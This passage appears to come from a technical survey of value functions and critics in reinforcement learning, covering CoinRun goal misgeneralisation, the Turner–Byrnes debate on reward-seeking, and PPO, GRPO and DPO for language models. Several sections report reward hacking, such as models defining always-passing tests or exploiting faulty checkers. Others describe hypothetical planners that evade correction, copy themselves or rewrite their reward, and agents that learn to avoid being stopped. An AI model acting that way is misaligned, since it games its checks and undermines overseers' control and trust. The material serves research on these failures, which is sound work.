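Langosco and colleagues also examined what the critic had learned, using 950 images from different stages of the levels to compare its forecasts with and without a coin in view. The forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So far the critic seems to match the actor, which also heads for the end of the level regardless of the coin.

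In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. Someone using the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have expected it to stop at the wall or come back to it, but the actor kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

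The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared most of their network. PPO's critic only scores actions the agent has taken, and no agent had walked through the wall during training. If the critic forecast 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it, stepping through would have a TD error of about −3 with PPO's discount of 0.999, and an update would make that step less probable. Further training with permeable walls would have pushed the actor towards the critic's forecasts, but the agents had no such training before the test.

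A critic's forecast can be accurate without showing what the actor is pursuing. In training, a character near the wall was nearly always about to touch a coin, so a high forecast there was correct whether the actor was heading for the wall, the coin or the right-hand side of the screen.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it where there were twice as many chests as keys and tested it where there were twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A critic trained on the first version should assign a high value to picking up a key, because keys were scarce and led to reward. That value wouldn't show whether the agent would stop collecting keys once it had enough.

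Researchers can also infer what an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, without reading any values. Langosco and colleagues tested whether recorded behaviour was better explained by a program heading for some goal or by a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a gridworld, they generated the paths of an agent that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Under their method, the probability that these paths were goal-directed was above 99.9%. It was about 7% for an agent that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised route. The method requires a list of possible goals in advance, which is easy to write for a gridworld but very hard for almost any other environment.

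### Which parts of the image raise the forecast?

A critic's forecast is easier to interpret if testers know what produced it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used *integrated gradients* to split a CoinRun critic's output into contributions from objects on the screen. This method raises the activity in a hidden layer from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect of each part of that activity on the forecast along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the forecast and what it would be with no activity in that layer.

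The coin was the game's only source of reward, so the forecast amounted to a discounted probability of finishing the level. Coins usually raised it, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. The method also exposed the network's mistakes. In one frame, the forecast jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's character for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

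To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers no longer received the signal they had identified with buzzsaws. They ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The signal found through the critic therefore mattered to the actor too, which is plausible because both used the same layers. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised buzzsaw failures to 32%, so the edited agent must still have been detecting some buzzsaws another way.

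It's tempting to conclude from the coin's positive contribution that the agent was pursuing coins. Hilton and colleagues explain why that would be unsafe. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the forecast by 2 percentage points, a network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In ordinary levels the forecasts would be the same, but the contributions would look quite different. Moving the coin away from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues did, is a better test because it breaks the link between the two. (The groups used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, so their critics may really have differed as well.)

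The method also works best on agents trained on many different levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its forecast rose smoothly during each level, apparently because the network had memorised how long the levels were. The contributions to the forecast came from irrelevant background objects. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features to be interpretable with 100,000 training levels, compared with 4% to 53% with 100. Their judgements were subjective, and they could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at. If the pattern is real, critics are hardest to interpret in agents that generalise badly, the agents testers most need to understand.

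### Turning values into readable rules

Another approach is to replace the network with something people can read. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate an agent that has learned action values. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. VIPER runs the tree, records which action the original network would choose in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data, and trains the tree again.

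VIPER gives more weight to states where mistakes matter more, as measured by the difference between the highest and lowest action values in each state. For the can-collecting robot, this difference is 1.1 on a low battery and 0.4 on a high one, so a low-battery state counts about three times as much. Ordinary imitation would weight both equally. A tree can also imitate an explicit policy, but a critic that stores only state values can't supply these weights.

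Engineers can check a small tree with automated proof tools, which is rarely possible with a large network. But the tree shows only what the agent does, not why. If VIPER's data came only from CoinRun's training levels, a tree that tested whether the coin was to the right would imitate the agent as well as one that tested whether the wall was to the right, so a reader could easily misunderstand the network. VIPER's weights also give no extra weight to a choice between two actions with equal values, even if one of them blocks a fire exit.

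### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

The CoinRun agent pursued something that had accompanied reward in training. Some researchers worry that a capable agent might instead pursue the reward signal itself, for example by taking control of the computer that issues it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main aim. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

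Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues from three main premises that this training doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek the button, even if the robot later works out what the button does. First, reward affects the robot only by changing its parameters. In REINFORCE, reward multiplies an update and is never an input to the policy. Second, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these are likely to be about rubbish and bins. Third, the robot hasn't pressed the button itself during training.

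One objection is that training selects agents with high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that as long as reward always comes with a full bin, training selects just as strongly for filling bins. This is persuasive when that condition holds. But suppose a faulty sensor gives a reward of 3 for shaking the bin in one episode out of ten. A robot that always fills the bin for a reward of 1 averages 1 per episode, while one that shakes it in the faulty episodes instead averages 1.2, so training favours the second robot. Even then, that robot may have learned only to shake bins, not to pursue reward in every form.

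The third premise matters more than how the agent stores its policy. Suppose filling the bin is worth 5 and pressing the button is worth 100, and an agent presses the button once by accident. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q-learning raises its estimate for the button from 0 to 10, and a greedy agent will press it again. With the same learning rate and a baseline of 5, a REINFORCE agent that had a 1% probability of pressing the button would now have a probability of over 99.99%. Turner accepts that early accidents could teach an agent to press the button, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

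Turner points out that convergence proofs for value-based methods require the agent to try everything, and that a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. This weakens the support the proofs seem to give the opposite view by guaranteeing that an agent finds the policy with the highest return, including any route to the button.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the world. He had already written that the choice of algorithm might matter, and that capable agents would probably care about reward to some lesser degree. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post, reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It includes a request for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Part of the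 dispute is about words, because a learning algorithm can maximise return while the policy it produces pursues something else, but the rest depends largely on whether the agent plans.

### Planning with learned values

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurable signals, such as exam results or heart rate, into a reward that suits each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the reward function over time. The proposal assumes that this feedback can reveal a bad combination of signals and that people can correct it before it does serious harm.

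Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, rejects both assumptions for sufficiently capable agents. One of his objections is that an agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into reporting it. Adjusting the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something harmful. He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that reward functions are harder to get right because they are written in code, not natural language.

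Byrnes's other objection is about an actor-critic agent that imagines possible plans and judges them with its learned value function. Training makes that function approximate the reward on past experience, but an inventive plan is by definition unlike past experience. If the plan turns out badly, the reward corrects the value function only afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to rewrite its reward function.

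Byrnes illustrates this with people who refuse to try an addictive drug. On his account, the brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but these people act on a learned judgement that taking it would be bad. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is usually welcome in people, but an engineer who relied on a reward function to control an agent wouldn't want the agent to do the same.

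Turner and Byrnes agree that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. Turner concludes that engineers should use reward to build good decision-making habits, while Byrnes concludes that nobody yet knows which reward function would make a capable planner safe. Byrnes's conclusion relies on stronger assumptions than the difference between reward and value, including that the planner can foresee and evade its operators' corrections. He grants that the usual cycle of training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well today.

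### Three uses of a value function

Some agents, such as those trained with PPO, use a value function only during training. Turner's argument is about agents like these, and the permeable wall example shows that their critics can be poor guides to their behaviour. Other agents, such as DQN, consult their values for every action. Those values show exactly which action comes next, though a high value may still reflect a means to a goal, the goal itself or a mistaken estimate. Neither author's argument was written for agents of this kind, but goal misgeneralisation seems just as possible in them.

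In the third design, a planner searches through imagined futures. A typical planner scores a sequence of $n$ actions by

$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_n + \gamma^n \hat V(s_n)$$

where the hats mark predictions. Byrnes's argument is strongest when the last term dominates. With a steady reward and a discount of 0.9, that term makes up 73% of the score for a three-step search but only 12% for a 20-step one. A planner that looks far ahead and computes the rewards from the actual reward function comes close to pursuing reward by design. Turner says as much about AIXI, an idealised planner that no computer could run, but doubts that it resembles any agent people will train.

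Three agents with the same CoinRun critic would behave differently depending on how they chose actions. The PPO actor runs through the wall. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring position where the critic's value estimate was highest would stay at the wall. A planner that correctly predicted the reward for touching a coin would collect any coin within reach of its search and otherwise head for the wall.

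Engineers can tell which design an agent uses by changing the value it predicts for one outcome and watching whether its behavior changes. As with the repaired critic described earlier, only an agent that still consults its value function will respond. In PPO, the edit must not change any layers the critic shares with the actor. A planner's response should weaken as its search gets longer.

Testing for reward-seeking requires a different experiment, in which the agent knows how its reward is produced and has to choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. CoinRun can't settle this because its agents could get the reward only by touching the coin. If an agent chose the reward alone across many unrelated tasks, that would be evidence against Turner's view, especially if the agent had never done so in training. Testing Byrnes's argument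 would require an agent that plans, and engineers would look for plans that score differently under its learned values than under its reward. Some of the plans he worries about can't be undone, so those tests would have to run in simulation, and a planner that recognises a simulation may choose differently there.

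## Which of these methods train language models, and what follows for controlling them?

Most reinforcement learning for language models trains an explicit policy, usually with PPO or a similar algorithm. The main choice is whether to also train a critic. Many open projects dropped critics after early 2025, and some have since brought them back. It is unclear whether this choice affects how often a model exploits flaws in its reward, because the most relevant experiments compare only methods without critics.

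### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the transition involves no chance. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token, and the reward usually comes only then.

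In each state, the network outputs a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. This is an explicit policy whose preferences are the logits. Unlike most of the agents in earlier sections, a language model can already do something useful before reinforcement learning starts, because it has learned to predict text. Engineers can compare every later version with this starting point, called the *reference model*.

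### PPO with a critic

The classic form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) works like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. A *reward model* learns to score the preferred answers higher. If two answers score $r_w$ and $r_l$, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A difference of 1 means 73%.
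3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. A critic forecasts the final score after each token, and the program turns these forecasts into advantages with GAE.
5. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

A penalty also discourages the model from moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the full objective is

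$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reward model scores finished answers, and the critic predicts that score while the answer is still being written. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer to a maths problem is right, and 0 otherwise. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the model sets up the right equation and 0.1 after it makes an arithmetic slip. The final answer is wrong. Without discounting, the TD errors are +0.2 for the equation, −0.6 for the slip and −0.1 for the rest. At $\lambda = 0$, PPO therefore reinforces the equation, even though the final answer is wrong, and discourages the slip.

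### GRPO: a group average instead of a critic

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program compares their rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

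where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The group mean is an estimate of the state value of the prompt, so GRPO still estimates one value per prompt, but it stores none and has no forecast for any later state.

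*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clipping and KL penalty. Both methods train the same kind of explicit policy.

GRPO saves a lot of memory by doing without a critic, which is usually as big as the language model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving at close to half of a training run's memory. But GRPO needs several answers per prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it often uses far more of them than PPO does.

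The drawback is that GRPO can't separate the good parts of an answer from the bad. In the maths example, it would give the correct equation the same −1 as the slip. The equation should also appear in successful answers, where it gets +1, so the error averages out over many samples. With fewer samples, the error adds noise to the updates.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving rare successes the most weight in GRPO. If one answer in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. This helps on hard problems, but if the rare success came from exploiting a fault in the grading, the update reinforces the exploit just as strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which reduces the two advantages to 0.94 and 0.5. According to *OR Else* (2026), the work behind Dr. GRPO also found that the standard method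 can have the unintended effect of favouring longer answers.

A critic could also help people supervise a model, because a sudden fall in its predicted reward marks a step worth checking. GRPO has no critic, so developers who use it have to get such predictions another way. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines the action value of a reasoning step as the probability that the answer ends up correct, and trains a separate model to estimate it. Another option is to sample several continuations from points within each answer and average their rewards. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that this takes a great deal of computation. Sixteen continuations from each of ten points would mean 160 extra partial answers for every full one.

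### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given reward model, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

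$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, the reward model scores it 1, and every other answer scores 0.

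| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the answer under $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The formula is the same whether the answer's extra point reflects better quality or an error in the reward model. Such an error barely changes behaviour when the KL penalty is strong, but can completely determine it when the penalty is weak. TRPO limits the change in each update but lets small changes accumulate. The KL penalty discourages total change because it measures divergence from a fixed model. However, it is averaged over prompts, so behaviour on rare prompts can change a great deal while adding little to the penalty.

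### DPO: solving for the reward

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a 2023 method, turns this solution round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's prediction about a pair of answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $\log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The program can therefore train the policy on the comparisons directly, by minimising

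$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. This needs no separate reward model, no critic and no new answers from the model. DPO learns offline, from other people's records or the model's old ones. If a model trained with DPO behaves differently from one trained with PPO, the cause may be this difference in data, since both have explicit policies.

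The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, not on either probability. Suppose both start at 2%. Raising the preferred answer to 4% and lowering the other to 1% gives the same loss as lowering them to 1% and 0.25%. In practice, the probability of preferred answers often does fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log ratio equals minus a KL divergence:

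$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

During DPO training, the average change in log-probability over answers sampled from the reference model can't be positive. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so the log-probability of those answers has to fall on average as the policy moves away from the reference model. The probability goes to other answers, which people may never have compared. A low DPO loss is therefore weak evidence about what the model will write.

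### Are the logits action values?

Rafailov and colleagues also claim that a language model's logits are always the optimal action values for some reward, which seems to remove the distinction between implicit and explicit policies. They apply the earlier result about soft Q-learning, that the best policy is a softmax over the optimal action values, to single tokens. A language model's token probabilities are a softmax over its logits, so the logits can serve as $Q^*$. Subtracting the value of the next state then recovers a reward, as it did for the can-collecting robot. Under mild assumptions, each set of action values matches exactly one reward function.

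This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it only says that the logits match some reward. That is true of any logits, even those of an untrained network that outputs gibberish, though the matching reward would then favour gibberish. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward may not be well behaved. As with soft Q-learning, adding 10 to every logit would also raise the forecast returns without changing the policy.

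The methods still differ in what they compare the network's outputs with during training. Q-learning corrects its outputs to match observed rewards and its own later estimates, while PPO, GRPO and DPO never measure how well a logit predicts future reward. If the two kinds of training produced identical networks, a tester would have to treat them identically, but their behaviour could diverge if each were trained further with its own method.

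For a policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single token is that token's advantage, so DPO may provide some of the per-token information that GRPO lacks. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The per-token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. They present the result as qualitative, and it rests on a handful of examples.

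### Training language models by Q-learning

Some researchers train language models on action values. According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values is so unlike predicting text that engineers usually have to add new output layers with untrained weights, which can't draw directly on what the model has already learned about likely next tokens. *Q-SFT* instead recasts Q-learning as a kind of supervised fine-tuning.

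The problems described in the section on value-based agents also get worse with language. When choosing among 100,000 tokens with equal true values and independent standard normal errors in their estimates, the highest estimate is too high by about 4.4 on average, compared with 1.54 for ten actions. A long answer may contain tens of thousands of tokens, and one-step targets would have to carry the final reward back through all of them.

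### Steering a model without retraining it

A value function can also change what a model writes while leaving its weights alone. In *value-guided decoding*, a program adjusts the probabilities each time the model chooses a token:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 70% and token B 30%, and the value function estimates a 20% chance of an acceptable answer after A and 80% after B. Combining the two with $\beta = 0.25$ raises B's probability to 83%. No network outputs that figure directly, so the combined policy is implicit, although the language model's own policy is explicit.

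*Proxy tuning*, a related method, takes the adjustment from two smaller models. It multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio of a small retrained model's probabilities to those of the same small model before retraining. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the logarithm of this ratio acts as an advantage.

With exact values for the KL-penalised task, steering and retraining would produce the same policy. In practice they differ.

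| | Steering | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Switch off the value function | Reload the old weights |
| Changing its strength | Change $\beta$ at any time | Usually train again |
| Cost | Extra computation for every token | One large cost, then none |
| A wrong forecast | Changes the output at once | Biases updates until real rewards correct the critic |

Errors in the values are the main risk. If B's true chance of leading to an acceptable answer is 10%, steering still raises B's probability to 83% whenever the choice comes up. PPO's critic might make the same error, but the model would then write answers containing B and get low rewards for them. The value function may also have learned its forecasts from answers the unsteered model wrote. Those forecasts then assume that steering stops after the current token, the same mismatch that affected stored cost values when operators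 changed the price.

Searching harder can worsen the effect of errors in the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step, to find the most probable answers under a DPO model. By their theory, this amounts to searching for high reward. On 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial answers raised how often the model beat human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the results worse, and the answers became extremely long. They think the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

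Steering is reversible, which helps operators who made a mistake. But it is a weak safeguard for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the value function.

### Have critics come back?

Early RLHF relied mainly on PPO. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open projects largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, partly to save memory and partly because the critics' value estimates were unreliable.

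*VAPO* traced the unreliability partly to GAE. When $\lambda$ is 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, so in long answers the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. *VAPO* trains the critic on actual final rewards, starts training it before the actor, and sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ for an answer of $l$ tokens. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the final reward has a weight of about 14% at the first token of any long answer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, these and other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 5 with ordinary PPO to 60.4, more than ten points above the best method without a critic. *VAPO* also uses several techniques from methods without a critic, so the critic doesn't account for the whole difference.

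Later methods had another reason to use critics. An agent that writes software may take minutes on one attempt and hours on another, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use one attempt per prompt and a critic. The critic makes two updates for each of the actor's, consistent with older theory that the critic should learn faster. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, their method scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO and 23.0% before training. They report that developers used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

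Critics still need careful engineering. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, a test that any sound method should pass. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It failed again when they gave the critic's predictions more influence on the actor's updates, and they fixed this by keeping those predictions between 0 and 1, the range of possible rewards. On larger tasks, their full method matched or beat a group method that used 16 answers per prompt, when both used the same total number of answers.

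Engineers often judge a critic by its *explained variance*:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, points out that a negative explained variance means the critic adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues found that a high explained variance can also be misleading. When the training target contained the critic's own forecasts, explained variance measured against that target quickly approached 1 because the critic had learned to match those forecasts, but training remained unstable.

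Wei and colleagues provide the most careful comparison, with over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective but estimated advantages differently. The results depended on the *batch size*, the number of answers per update. In maths, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run.

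They explain this by how closely an update points along the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine of the angle between them is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

$\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited data. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 256 answers, PPO's cosine is 0.47 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 65,536 answers, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.97. Longer tasks are noisier, which favours critics. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) states that group averages are generally not enough to replace a critic in ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks.

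On terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time. A developer may therefore decide whether to use a critic based on computing time, without considering supervision.

None of these papers shows how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their closed models. Publishing a model's weights wouldn't show whether its training used a critic, because developers normally discard the critic afterwards. The newest critics would also be hard to keep as monitors. Qi and colleagues sometimes gave theirs the correct answer, and Wei and colleagues gave theirs the tests that would grade the terminal agent's work. Such a critic can't make the same forecasts in deployment, where nobody has the answer yet.

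### Leaving attempts out of training

Developers often cap the length of answers and leave the truncated ones out of training, because a reward for an unfinished answer is misleading. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can change what the model learns. If neither the actor nor the critic learns from truncated answers, training maximises the expected reward *given that* the answer is finished.

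Suppose a concise style finishes 90% of its answers, with an average reward of 0.5 on those, while a rambling style finishes 10%, with an average reward of 0.9. If truncated answers get no reward, the concise style averages 0.45 overall and the rambling one 0.09. Training that drops truncated answers favours rambling, because only the 0.5 and 0.9 count. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model this way on coding problems, the share of truncated answers approached 100%. Training the critic on all answers, and the actor only on finished ones, gave much better results. With two further changes to the critic, their method stayed stable on all three tasks they tried, though they show only one run per method and task.

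The same arithmetic should apply when a supervisor stops an agent mid-task. If a stopped attempt counts as a failure, both PPO and GRPO make the steps before the stop less probable, and the agent can learn to avoid being stopped. If the program drops stopped attempts, the agent has no direct incentive to avoid stops, much like the indifferent Q-learning agents in the section on interruption. Zhou and colleagues' remedy would bring the incentive back, because the critic would again count a stop as a loss.

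Dropping the attempts also has a drawback. If supervisors mostly stop attempts that are going badly, the remaining ones make a risky approach look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues studied truncation, not human intervention, so this prediction still needs testing.

### Does the algorithm change reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means getting a higher reward without doing the task better. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three algorithms on questions about images, some of which a model should refuse to answer. In their stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and any other response earned −1. A larger model then judged how many of the trained model's answers were hacks.

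| Algorithm | Answers judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO with different clipping limits. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO. Yao and colleagues say GRPO hacked less because it dilutes extreme rewards in this way. But GRPO also gained reward most slowly in the small models, so it might have hacked as much with more training. A lower learning rate might also have made RLOO look just as resistant to hacking.

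The reward mattered about as much as the algorithm. In a separate comparison, a reward based only on the form of the answer led to hacking in 42.6% of the smallest model's answers. A reward that also compared the content with reference answers reduced this to 25.5%. Keeping the form-only reward but using a 32-billion-parameter model reduced it to 18.3%.

Other experiments suggest that GRPO does not reliably prevent models from exploiting flawed rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO trained models against a faulty automatic checker, using only 320 sampled answers per run. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes occurred in all five runs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that models learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO.

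Other changes can have a larger effect than changing the algorithm. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to write code learned to define its own test function that always passed, and did so in 49.8% of its answers. Adding a penalty during training reduced this to almost zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

All the algorithms in these experiments train explicit policies without critics, so the experiments can't show whether a critic increases or reduces reward hacking, or how PPO compares with DPO. Either effect of a critic is plausible. A critic can assign credit to the exact tokens that exploit a loophole, so the model might learn the exploit sooner. But it could also assign blame more precisely if the reward later penalizes the exploit.

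In theory, how diverse a model's answers remain depends on the learning target. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. The average policy-gradient update raises the first answer's preference twice as much as the second's, because the model samples it twice as often. The gap between them keeps growing as long as the model sometimes gets the question wrong. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the two correct answers keep their original ratio of 2 to 1. Q-learning moves both values towards 1, so a softmax over them would eventually give both answers equally often. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) provides a suitable test, training language models to find paths through a network with either policy gradients or Q-learning, where Q-learning uses the logits as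 action values.

Wei and colleagues' design would suit the question about critics, since it changes little besides the advantage estimates. Researchers could train models with PPO and GRPO on the same reward function, which would have a known loophole, then compare how much the models exploit it, how varied their answers are, and their KL divergence from the reference model. They would need to compare versions that have reached the same level of reward, because otherwise a method that learns more slowly will look safer than it is.
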